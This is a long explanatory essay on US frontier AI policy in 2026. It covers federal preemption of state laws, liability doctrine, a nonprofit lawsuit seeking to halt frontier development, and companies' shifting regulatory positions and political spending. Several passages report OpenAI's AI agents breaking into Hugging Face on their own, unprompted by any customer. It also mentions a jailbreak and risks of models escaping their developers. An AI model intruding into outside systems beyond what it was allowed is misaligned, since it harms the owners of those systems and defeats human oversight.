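The only frontier safety laws in the US are state laws, and state law also governs most lawsuits over injuries. Congress could override the safety laws without overriding injury law, or the reverse. This power, called preemption, rests on the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, which makes federal law override state law where the two conflict. The Center for Justice & Democracy, a group that defends the right to sue, stresses in its *Fact Sheet* that displacing a state's regulations is very different from displacing its injury law.

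### Ceilings, floors and freezes

Suppose Congress requires frontier developers to have a yearly safety audit, and Illinois wants one every six months. Illinois can add the second audit if the federal law is a floor, but not if it is a ceiling. A freeze stops states from enforcing certain laws for a fixed number of years, so Illinois would have to wait for it to end.

When a federal law does not say whether states can set stricter rules, a court may still strike down a state law if a company cannot obey both, or if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do. Bills therefore often list the state laws they leave in place, and one bill can treat different subjects differently. Mondaq's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* describes a bill that leaves generally applicable law in place throughout, overrides conflicting state law in some parts, and lets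 states offer stronger protection in two others.

### From the moratorium to the Great American AI Act

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Amodei had campaigned against the provision because Congress was offering no federal AI law in exchange. Supporters tried and failed to revive the idea in a defence bill that autumn.

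President Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that sought a "minimally burdensome" national policy, according to Mayer Brown's *President Trump Issues Executive Order on “Ensuring a National Policy Framework* (2025). A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so this one relied on lawsuits and federal funding. It gave the Attorney General 30 days to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, as ArentFox Schiff's *White House Issues Executive Order Seeking a National AI Policy Framework* explains. AGORA's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* adds that states with conflicting laws could lose federal broadband funding.

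New York and Illinois enacted their frontier laws despite the order, and the administration seemed more interested in other kinds of state law. In July 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported on a federal proposal that singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed.

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on 4 June 2026, would have imposed a three-year freeze on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. In return, it offered the states' defenders federal rules requiring developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and hire federally licensed auditors. The law firm Taft saw the narrow, temporary freeze as an attempt at compromise on the issue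 that had stalled earlier bills, according to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026).

The draft would have barred states from writing rules for building models but left them much of their other authority. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, it spared laws about how people use or deploy AI, laws that apply to every industry, and lawsuits under common law, which judges develop case by case. State attorneys general could also have received the incident and audit reports and asked courts to stop violations of the federal rules.

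Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the sponsors planned to "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. The draft would also have displaced a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. ARI's president, Brad Carson, objected that the draft turned a minimum standard into a maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

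The freeze also depended on separating development from deployment, which is hard to do. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* raises the question of where one ends and the other begins. If a state forbade companies to offer any model that helps users make a pathogen, the rule would formally cover deployment, but a developer might have to train its models differently to comply. A court would have to decide whether the freeze applied. The freeze would be much more likely to block a state rule about models that only a company's own staff use, because states would find it harder to present that as a rule about deployment.

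### The case for one national rule

The White House mainly argues that a patchwork of state laws makes AI more expensive to develop. The added cost is small so far because the three frontier laws mostly match. It could rise if forty more states wrote their own definitions.

A better argument for federal rules is that one state shouldn't decide for the whole country. Building a separate model for each state is impractical, so a frontier developer will usually follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. If California passed SB 27, the pacing bill introduced in its legislature in December 2026, it could slow the development of models used by Texans, who cannot vote for California's legislators. The federal government also has classified information about weapons and hacking, and it alone can negotiate with China. These are good reasons for Congress to legislate on frontier models, but they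 don't justify stopping the states from legislating before it does.

### The case for leaving states free

States have acted without waiting for Congress. Rubenstein (2026) argues in *The Myth of Inevitability* that unless Congress acts, states have a political opportunity, and perhaps a moral duty, to protect their citizens. States can also try different rules. Illinois will require audits but New York will not, so by 2030 it may be clear whether audits found anything that disclosure missed.

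State laws also give companies a reason to accept a federal law. A developer facing several strict state laws may agree to federal inspections in return for a single set of rules. If Congress had passed the 2025 moratorium, developers would already have had relief from state laws and much less reason to bargain. The Great American AI Act was better because it tied preemption to audits, but DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) points out that its transparency and audit duties would have expired after three years, along with the preemption. If the law had taken effect in July 2027, both would have ended in July 2030, and the country would have gone back to relying on the states unless Congress renewed the federal duties.

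### Where Congress stands

The draft's sponsors turned its frontier provisions into the FRONTIER Act in July, and Senate negotiators discussed overriding state AI laws that September. Anthropic's position on state law shifted during the year. Sunil (2026) reported in *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* that the company told Congress in June not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks. In October, Politico obtained a bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would have preempted some state laws and let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage.

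Hashim (2026) objected in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might prevent stronger rules later. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic had promised to revise it after the backlash. In November, Amodei wrote that a federal law should be "primarily" a floor and that states should be free to go further "in most areas". This position leaves states much more freedom than the bill did, though the two don't strictly contradict each other, since "most areas" leaves room for some preemption. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei's November position, and would allow preemption more readily for ordinary matters such as labelling AI content or deepfakes.

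| Proposal | Effect on state law | What Congress would add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moratorium (2025) | Ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws | Nothing |
| Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | Three-year freeze on laws about developing models | Safety frameworks, incident reports and licensed audits |
| Senate draft (September 2026) | Overrides state AI laws | A duty of care and a power to block unsafe models |
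| Anthropic's leaked draft (October 2026) | Overrides some state AI laws | Outside evaluation and a narrow power to block |
| SAFE AI Act outline (November 2026) | States may adopt stronger protections | Safety frameworks, outside checks and an emergency power |

None of these had become law by December 2026. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, and McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the House Democrats' AI commission had already criticised the June draft for not meeting the "enormity" of the problem. That makes a bare moratorium very unlikely. But a bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate, and then either the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described the White House in June as sceptical of strict requirements. In September the Attorney General, Todd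 Blanche, said of new AI laws, "We don't need it", according to Charles (2026), in *Attorney General Todd Blanche Rejects New AI Laws*. But in November Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reported that Trump had expressed openness to more guardrails. If he does sign a strong law, its supporters will probably have to accept some preemption in return.

### How liability works

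Someone harmed by an AI model can sue under existing tort law, the law of compensation for injuries. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Tort Reform Legislation* (2010) describes tort law as almost exclusively state law. The usual claim is negligence, for which the plaintiff must show that the developer owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused the harm through that failure.

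A common way to think about reasonable care comes from an American case of 1947, *United States v. Carroll Towing*. The judge, Learned Hand, proposed that a defendant is careless if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of a precaution, *P* is the probability of the accident it would prevent, and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose better monitoring would cost $20 million and cut the chance of a $3 billion hospital outage from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. It would prevent an expected loss of $30 million, so a developer that did without it would be negligent. If it cost $50 million, the developer could reasonably leave it out. Courts seldom do this arithmetic explicitly, and for frontier AI nobody knows *P* well.

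The duty of care is also uncertain. People generally have to avoid carelessly injuring others, but courts are more reluctant to hold them liable for crimes someone else commits. A legislature can settle the question by creating a statutory duty, as SB 1047 would have done and the Senate draft would do.

Causation is often harder to prove. If a criminal used a model to break into a bank, the bank would have to show that the break-in would not have happened if the developer had been careful. The developer might reply that several other models could have helped just as well, as Anthropic said about the Fable 5 jailbreak. It would also argue that the criminal was to blame. Both arguments are weaker when an AI agent attacks someone on its own, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. No human criminal came between the developer and the damage, so a plaintiff would have a simpler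 case to make.

### When the company cannot pay

The economist Steven Shavell analysed a more basic weakness in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company cannot pay more than it owns, so it has too little reason to prevent losses larger than that. If a catastrophe has probability *p* and would cause a loss *L*, and the company is worth *W*, then the payment it expects to make is

*p* × min(*L*, *W*)

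Suppose a company is worth $500 billion and its next model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $50 billion, but the company expects to pay only $5 billion because it can't pay more than it is worth. A $10 billion precaution that removed the danger would be worthwhile for society, but the company would save money by skipping it. The gap between expected harm and expected payment widens as the possible catastrophe grows, and liability provides no deterrent against a disaster that would leave no functioning courts.

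Compulsory insurance is one remedy. An insurer that had to cover the losses would charge more for dangerous models, inspect developers and perhaps refuse to cover reckless ones. American nuclear power stations are already insured partly this way. Each buys private insurance, and all of them contribute to a shared fund if one has a serious accident, though the law also limits what they owe.

Insurance can extend liability to larger accidents, but not to every catastrophe. According to the plaintiffs in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), Anthropic warned in a November filing, made before selling shares to the public, that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. A legislature could still require as much cover as insurers will sell, which would give insurers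 a financial reason to study the risk.

### Making liability stricter

Strict liability makes a defendant pay even if it was careful. Courts apply it to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. The law professor Gabriel Weil argued for extending it to advanced AI in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

Under negligence, a developer avoids liability by taking the precautions a court would expect. But a court can only expect precautions that somebody has thought of, and much of AI safety consists of unsolved problems. Under strict liability, a developer is liable for harm even if it took those precautions, so it gains from inventing better ones or from not releasing the model at all. However, it also pays for harms it could not have prevented, while most of a useful model's benefits go to other people, so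 it might hold back models that do much more good than harm.

Weil's more unusual proposal is meant to get round the limit on what a company can pay. He would let courts award punitive damages, which are payments beyond compensation, for near misses, meaning modest accidents that reveal the developer had been risking a far worse one. Suppose releasing a model creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $1 billion. The same carelessness creates a 10 per cent chance of a small accident that the company could easily pay for. If the court would add $10 billion to the damages for the small accident, the company's expected punitive damages when it releases the model are $1 billion, which equals the expected loss from the catastrophe.

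The arithmetic is correct, but a jury would have to estimate the 1 in 10,000 figure, and experts disagree about such numbers by factors of a hundred or more. American law would also have to change. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards should exceed nine times the compensation. For a $5 million break-in, that would be $45 million. If an escaped model harmed nobody, there would usually be no plaintiff and therefore no lawsuit.

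### Protecting companies that pass an inspection

Other proposals would make it harder to sue a careful developer by creating a safe harbour, a legal protection for anyone who meets certain conditions. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball, who also co-wrote the Carnegie paper on regulating companies, proposed that government-supervised private bodies certify developers, who would then be protected from tort claims. SB 813, a California bill from the same year, used a similar idea but did not become law.

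This approach is attractive because a specialist body would decide in advance what counts as careful. Otherwise, a jury decides years later, knowing that the accident happened, and different juries may disagree. A company might also volunteer for inspection to get the protection, even if the legislature lacked the votes to require inspection.

But a certified company would have less reason to take any precaution that the certificate did not require, even if its own engineers had found a new danger. The protection therefore depends on how good the inspector is. The Great American AI Act would have made licensed auditors immune from claims over models they had audited, though the developer would still have been liable under common law. If Congress also gave certified developers a safe harbour, someone hurt by a badly inspected model might have nobody to sue.

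A milder rule would let a certificate count as evidence of care without settling the case. The developer could show the jury that it had passed a serious inspection, and the plaintiff could still show that the developer had ignored a later warning.

Amodei rejects the stronger kind of safe harbour. In his November essay, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, he writes that obeying AI legislation should not protect a company from liability, and that regulation should not weaken existing tort law. He also thinks liability alone cannot ensure safety, so he wants "regulation *in addition to* existing product liability rules". Mowshowitz agrees, because he thinks the incentives liability gives companies do not line up with safety.

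Amodei would have AI companies pay when they fail to exercise reasonable care, with responsibility divided according to fault. This is close to ordinary negligence. It goes further than one would expect from a company trying to avoid trouble, but not as far as Weil's proposal. Anthropic would often owe little if a criminal defeated good safeguards, and it would owe nothing for catastrophes that reasonable care could not have prevented.

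### The lawsuit to stop frontier development

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco, asking a California court to stop them from developing or deploying new frontier models. No legislature had done this. The plaintiffs, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, are not asking for compensation.

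Their claim rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful. Two are using AI to improve itself recursively and trying to build AI that equals or surpasses human intelligence. The other three are releasing advanced models that could cause a catastrophe, break into outside computers or escape from the companies that built them.

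The plaintiffs also call this conduct a public nuisance, meaning that it unreasonably interferes with a right shared by the public, such as health or safety. They rely heavily on the companies' own statements, including Amodei's estimate of about a 25 per cent chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". They also cite incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face, which they say OpenAI did not discover for days.

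A private plaintiff can sue under this law only if the defendant's conduct has cost it money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023 in a medical association's suit against the insurer Aetna, so the nonprofits may meet this first requirement.

Winning the order will be much harder. The plaintiffs' best evidence is about hacking, because breaking into computers is already illegal and the companies have admitted to incidents. But a judge could respond by ordering better containment, without stopping all development. No statute makes it a crime to build superintelligence, and an executive's estimate of danger does not show that the company has broken a law. Courts also disagree about how far public nuisance law extends. A California appeals court upheld a nuisance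 ruling against makers of lead paint in 2017, while Oklahoma's highest court refused to apply nuisance law to opioid sales in 2021. No court had ruled on the AI companies' conduct in this case by mid-November.

States have brought similar cases. The Florida Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI in June under the state's consumer-protection law, alleging that the company misrepresented ChatGPT's safety. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reported that in September Florida asked the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until they had more safeguards. The timing suggests the motion may have influenced the pause, though OpenAI was also dealing with the aftermath of its agents' attacks. In October eight more states sued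 OpenAI, asking for penalties and an order against self-improving models unless the company can ensure that those models share human values.

Another lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, according to a CBS News report relayed by Bot Mutiny. Companies could therefore face claims both for developing AI too fast and for agreeing to slow down. Congress could resolve the conflict by stating which safety agreements are legal.

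A freeze like the one in the June draft would probably not block the San Francisco case, because the draft exempted laws that apply to every industry, as the Unfair Competition Law does. California's legislature could then be unable to pass a modest rule about training models, even though a California judge could in principle stop the training altogether.

### How long courts and states need

Courts develop liability rules mostly in response to accidents. After a serious one, lawyers gather evidence, a court rules, and the losing side usually appeals. If that takes four years and companies then improve their precautions, an industry could go through about four such rounds between 2027 and 2043. Someone who expects transformative AI in the 2040s can reasonably hope that courts will have worked out by then what a careful developer does, at least for harms that are common and that society can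 recover from, such as fraud, data theft or a chatbot's bad medical advice.

Someone who expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would not expect the courts to complete even one round of litigation by then. The threat of a lawsuit can still change a company's behaviour before any judgment, so liability has some value even on short timelines. But the threat weakens if the company's leaders think AI will have transformed or ruined the economy before a jury returns a verdict in 2031. For people who expect such short timelines, court orders that stop conduct in advance matter more than damages, and a judge can issue a temporary order within weeks if the evidence is good enough.

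The effect of a three-year freeze also depends on the forecast. If it began in July 2027, someone who expects transformative AI in 2045 would see the states lose three of their eighteen years to prepare, perhaps a reasonable trade for setting up federal audits. That person should worry more that Congress will keep extending the freeze or let the federal duties lapse in 2030. Someone with a short timeline would see the states lose their power over AI development during the only years that mattered, and the outcome would depend almost entirely on how good the federal rules were and how soon they applied. If the freeze began at once but auditors needed two years to get licensed, developers would face fewer rules during those two years than under state law alone. Congress could avoid that gap by keeping each state law in force until the federal duty that replaces it takes effect.

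## What do developers and commentators object to in frontier regulation as such?

Some objections apply to any rule for frontier developers, whether it requires a published report, an audit or a waiting period. The people who raise them do not all expect slow progress. Dean Ball, who proposed that private bodies certify developers, told a podcast run by the careers charity 80,000 Hours that he put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years above 80 per cent, and perhaps at 90.

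### Do the rules protect the leading companies?

Regulatory capture happens when an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees at the public's expense. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that companies often want regulation, because it can keep competitors out. *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (Frazier, 2026) applies this worry to AI. Frazier, who runs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, warns that high compliance costs and vague safety standards favour incumbents and could therefore worsen the concentration of power that safety advocates say they fear.

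This could happen even if every official were honest. Suppose a safety framework, an audit and the staff to manage them cost $10 million a year. That is 0.02 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, 2 per cent for one that takes in $500 million, and twice the revenue of a start-up that takes in $5 million.

Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, provides some evidence that regulation can favour large companies. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites and found that they used 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers in the week after enforcement began in 2018. The sites tended to keep the biggest suppliers, such as Google and Facebook, and the market became 17 per cent more concentrated. Most of the effect had faded by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising.

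That law covers nearly every website with European visitors, whereas a frontier law can leave small companies out. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer says the rules should apply only to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories" (Lehane, 2026). Anthropic's thresholds would have much the same effect. A company that spends $1 billion a year on research can afford $10 million for compliance.

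Such a company might suffer more from delay if it had to wait months for one of the few qualified evaluators while its larger rivals already had theirs. The leading companies could also shape the tests, because they have the most experts to send to the committees that write them. Anthropic suggests that officials rate evaluators and randomly assign highly rated ones to developers, which would at least stop a large company from picking a friendly one.

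### Smaller firms and open-weight developers

Frazier says start-ups dispute that revenue thresholds spare them. He doesn't say how much they pay, but an exempt company can still face costs. It may need a lawyer to confirm the exemption, and large customers may ask it for the same documents that a frontier developer has to publish. It may also have to prepare for crossing the threshold. Frazier thinks legislators should focus less on what a bill formally exempts and more on what companies experience. They could find this out cheaply by surveying exempt firms a year after a law takes effect.

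Open-weight developers have a more serious complaint, because they cannot meet some duties. A company that has published a model's weights cannot monitor everyone who runs the model or switch it off in an emergency. A law that required every developer to do these things would in practice ban open weights above the threshold.

Lehane replies that a frontier law would not cover most open models, because they compete on cost, control and speed of response rather than at the frontier. But he also expects open models to come increasingly close to today's frontier. If the threshold stays where it is, the law will eventually cover them. Legislators who want to protect open models therefore need to keep raising the threshold, and to decide what happens when an open model has an ability that is dangerous no matter who uses it.

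### Should the law govern uses and not models?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in a 2024 essay, *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property*, that no test of a model alone can show that it is safe. A bank employee and a thief could ask a model for the same polite email to a customer, and the model would have no information to distinguish them, though only the thief's use is criminal. Narayanan and Kapoor would put more of the defences where the harm occurs, for example in the filters that catch fraudulent email.

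In its March 2025 submission to the White House, Google wanted the law to hold whoever controls each step responsible for that step, because a developer often cannot see how customers use its model. Frazier calls most AI "Boring AI" and says legislators should not treat it like the powerful kind.

This argument is persuasive for fraud, hiring and medical advice, but less so for the risks that frontier proposals mostly target. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, no customer had asked them to, so a law about customers' behaviour would have applied to nobody. Such a law also wouldn't cover a company that uses a model to automate its own research, or a spy who steals the weights. And a law against making biological weapons does little to deter someone willing to die in the attack.

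Legislators can do both. AB 1864, one of the California bills that Lehane endorsed in September, would require companies that sell synthetic genes, or machines for making them, to follow federal screening standards. It would impede would-be attackers whichever model they had used, including a foreign or stolen one.

### Do regulators know enough?

Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner can gather the knowledge that millions of people use to decide what to buy, make or sell. Amodei concedes what he calls the "Hayekian point", that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions and so write rules that are burdensome and ineffective.

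His evidence comes from Anthropic's own safety policy. He writes that when the company gives itself a fixed list of requirements for future models, requirements that turn out to matter very little can easily take up 95 per cent of the compliance work, and some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. If a company with full access to its own models makes this mistake, a legislature will probably do worse, and will find its mistakes harder to correct.

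Frazier gives the example of proposals in Utah and Washington to make companion chatbots remind people, sometimes every hour, that they are talking to an AI. Nobody knows whether the reminders would work, and people might learn to ignore important notices too. He wants laws to pay for research on whether they work, and to expire unless legislators renew them.

Hayek's argument fits frontier AI only in part, because a few companies, rather than millions of people, hold most of the knowledge about the most capable models. A government can require those companies to share what they know, and it has its own classified knowledge of weapons and hacking. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) recommends "radical optionality", in which governments avoid overregulation for now but quickly build up the means to respond later. OpenAI similarly proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI),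 the Commerce Department's testing body, take on new duties only as it gains staff and money.

The knowledge objection is therefore strongest against detailed technical rules and much weaker against disclosure and embedded evaluators, which are ways of gathering information.

### Would oversight give the state too much power?

Critics fear that if an agency could inspect every frontier model and decide which ones a company may sell, an administration could quietly offer approval in return for help with surveillance, or withhold it from a company that criticised the president. The government's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 gives this fear a basis in actual events.

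Amodei shares some of it. He thinks powerful AI could become "the ultimate tool of autocracy", and that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of it. His remedies would limit the state directly:

- He would ban the use of fully autonomous weapons inside the United States.
- Officials could no longer buy Americans' personal data from companies for bulk analysis.
- A person facing government action, such as a prosecution, would have the right to advice from an AI at least as capable as the one the government was using.

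Lehane answers the objection differently, arguing that frontier laboratories already largely set their own rules, so publicly accountable standards would reduce the concentration of power. He is right that the laboratories would still hold power if the state did not. But a company cannot imprison anyone, and moving a decision from six competing companies to one government may leave fewer people in control of it.

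In June 2026 the government acted without frontier legislation by using export law. Someone who fears the state therefore has a reason to want a statute that limits what officials can do, as well as a reason to fear one that gives them more discretion. The strength of these reasons depends on the measure, since a rule that a company must publish its test results gives officials very little leverage, while a power to approve each release gives them a great deal.

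### What have the companies asked for?

OpenAI made the broadest argument for public control in its June 2026 blueprint for federal law. It wrote that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately determine the rules, and it did not want any one laboratory or interest group to decide the pace of AI. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Governments Must Lead on AI Governance* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, making the same case to G7 leaders: "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine". He said technologists have special knowledge about AI, but citizens should make the rules.

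This is an argument about legitimacy. Frontier models can harm people who never bought them and have no vote in the company, so an elected government should decide how much risk is acceptable. The argument doesn't depend on whether OpenAI is careful or when transformative AI arrives.

The detailed proposals give the government less power than the argument seems to require. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before public release, but it could only recommend changes. If CAISI missed its deadline, even for lack of staff, the company could release the model without penalty. Congress would also override state laws on the same risks. OpenAI could reply that legislatures usually write rules and leave companies to apply them. But if CAISI found a grave danger and the company disagreed, elected officials would have no say under this plan.

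The other companies have mostly asked for less in public, and several have changed direction since 2023.

| Company | 2023–24 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Gave SB 1047 qualified support | Supported state transparency laws; opposed the federal moratorium | Compulsory outside testing and a power to block models; from September, slower development |
| OpenAI | Proposed licences, then opposed SB 1047 | A voluntary federal partnership and relief from state laws | Compulsory testing without a veto; from September, shared standards for when to slow or stop |
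| Google | Opposed SB 1047 | Federal override of state laws on frontier models | Signed the White House accord |
| Meta | Opposed SB 1047 | Defended open weights; refused to sign the EU code of practice | Signed the White House accord |
| Microsoft | Proposed licences | Signed the EU code of practice | Its head agreed with Amodei's call for a slowdown |
| xAI (now SpaceX's AI division) | Its owner, Elon Musk, supported SB 1047 | Signed only the safety chapter of the EU code | Signed the White House accord |

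Meta said in July 2025 that the EU's code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. xAI accepted the code's safety chapter but called other parts of the law and the code harmful to innovation. A company can support rules meant to prevent catastrophe while opposing rules on other subjects, such as copyright.

### Why did they change?

In May 2023 Altman told the Senate that a new agency should license the most capable models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls the companies' promises from this period "fickle".

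A longer timeline cannot explain OpenAI's retreat, because Altman had grown more confident. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI knew how to build artificial general intelligence. The company said it wanted relief from state laws because of competition with China. But it also stood to save money and trouble by agreeing with the new administration, which disliked regulation, whereas the previous one had wanted safety commitments. The public record is consistent with either motive.

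By September 2026 OpenAI had changed direction again. Lehane announced support for four California bills, and said the company had reconsidered some of them because of a recent jump in capabilities. He also proposed that companies promptly notify any organisation whose security their models get past during development. The proposal seems to be a response to the break-in at Hugging Face two months earlier. He gave a commercial reason too, saying that customers will not adopt AI they do not trust.

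OpenAI's staff may have pushed the company in the same direction. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, withdrew a $25 million donation to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI rules, after a backlash from employees. They also say that Lehane had helped found the group. According to OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), the company gave nothing to such groups and Brockman acted in a personal capacity. New capabilities, an embarrassing incident, staff anger and voter hostility all came within a few months, so nobody outside the company can tell which mattered most.

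Anthropic's move from disclosure to binding rules also had little to do with a new forecast. In October 2024 Amodei wrote that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, and his estimate in June 2026 was, if anything, slightly later. He attributed the move to evidence, above all from Claude Mythos Preview. He also said a "remarkable public backlash" had made policymakers more open to action, and rejected the view in the industry that AI just needs better marketing.

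His call in September to slow development did reflect a changed view of the pace of progress, as well as the Hugging Face incident. Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, said in October that full recursive self-improvement would more likely become possible in 2027 than in 2028, his previous estimate.

Commercial interest could explain the same behaviour. A leading company may benefit when everyone slows down, and Karpf notes that Anthropic was telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. Anthropic's delay of its next training run is some evidence of sincerity, because it was costly and no law required it, but the company's motives could still be mixed.

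The White House accord is weaker evidence of its signatories' views. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a single page that President Trump called "morally binding", and lists Nvidia as the sixth signatory. Amodei signed but called it only "a start", while David Sacks treated it as an achievement in itself. Google, Meta and xAI may have signed because the summer's incidents worried them, because the president had invited them, or because the accord required so little.

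### What did the money do in the midterms?

Much of the political spending went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million by 6 November, with $27.9 million from industry-backed groups that wanted light regulation and $44.4 million from groups that wanted stronger rules. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) uses a different tracker and gives a total of $79 million across 68 seats. Neither figure includes the final reports, which were due on 3 December.

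Leading the Future, the main industry-backed network, wants one national rulebook that overrides state laws. It launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife gave another $25 million before he withdrew the later donation. Public First is the main opposing network, and Anthropic gave $40 million to its nonprofit arm. Some other groups that wanted stronger rules drew on tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors.

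Companies also lobby directly. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta spent $5.8 million, Nvidia $1.9 million, Anthropic $1.01 million and OpenAI $920,000, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*. These totals cover every subject the companies lobbied on.

The two networks fought hardest over a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, and Leading the Future's spending may have contributed, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety and later called for "aggressive federal regulation". Fortune (2026) concluded in June that AI companies were getting very little in return for their spending.

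*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the AI super PACs were changing tactics by autumn because voters in both parties disliked AI. Leading the Future even spent $200,000 on a Republican who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. In November it won safe seats but lost the competitive ones. Gage counts three such losses, while *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) counts only the Senate race in South Carolina. Most of the Democrats that Public First backed won, and most of its Republicans lost. Two other groups that wanted stronger rules opposed ten general-election candidates between them, and all ten lost.

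*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that win rates can mislead. The cryptocurrency industry's largest network reported winning 86 of 93 races, but its candidate had been the favourite in 74 of them, and it won only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. The perfect record against those ten candidates has a similar weakness, because most were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and many would have lost anyway.

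Polls differ widely on how much AI matters to voters. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a poll in which fewer than 0.5 per cent of voters named AI or data centres as their most important issue. Gage cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Much of the gap comes from the different questions, because someone can care about several issues but name only one as the most important.

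The industry also lost 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres. These votes are poor evidence of demand for testing frontier models, because people may oppose a data centre over electricity prices, noise or land. Amodei sees the hostility as largely an outlet for wider economic anxiety.

Hashim concludes that AI did not decide most people's votes but that strong legislation became much more likely. Democrats won large majorities, and members of Congress have less reason to fear industry money. He also expects companies to soften their opposition to avoid upsetting the new Congress. If he is right, some companies will announce more support for regulation in 2027, at least partly because of the election.

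### What does a company's interest show?

Nearly everyone in this debate has something to gain. Anthropic might profit from rules that slow its rivals, and Andreessen and Horowitz's firm invests in AI start-ups, which might profit from fewer rules. Frazier advises readers to take Amodei seriously but remember that he has "skin in the game".

An interest weakens a person's testimony because it makes them likely to say the same thing whether or not it is true. Bayes' rule shows by how much:

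odds after hearing a claim = odds before × (chance they would say it if true ÷ chance they would say it if false)

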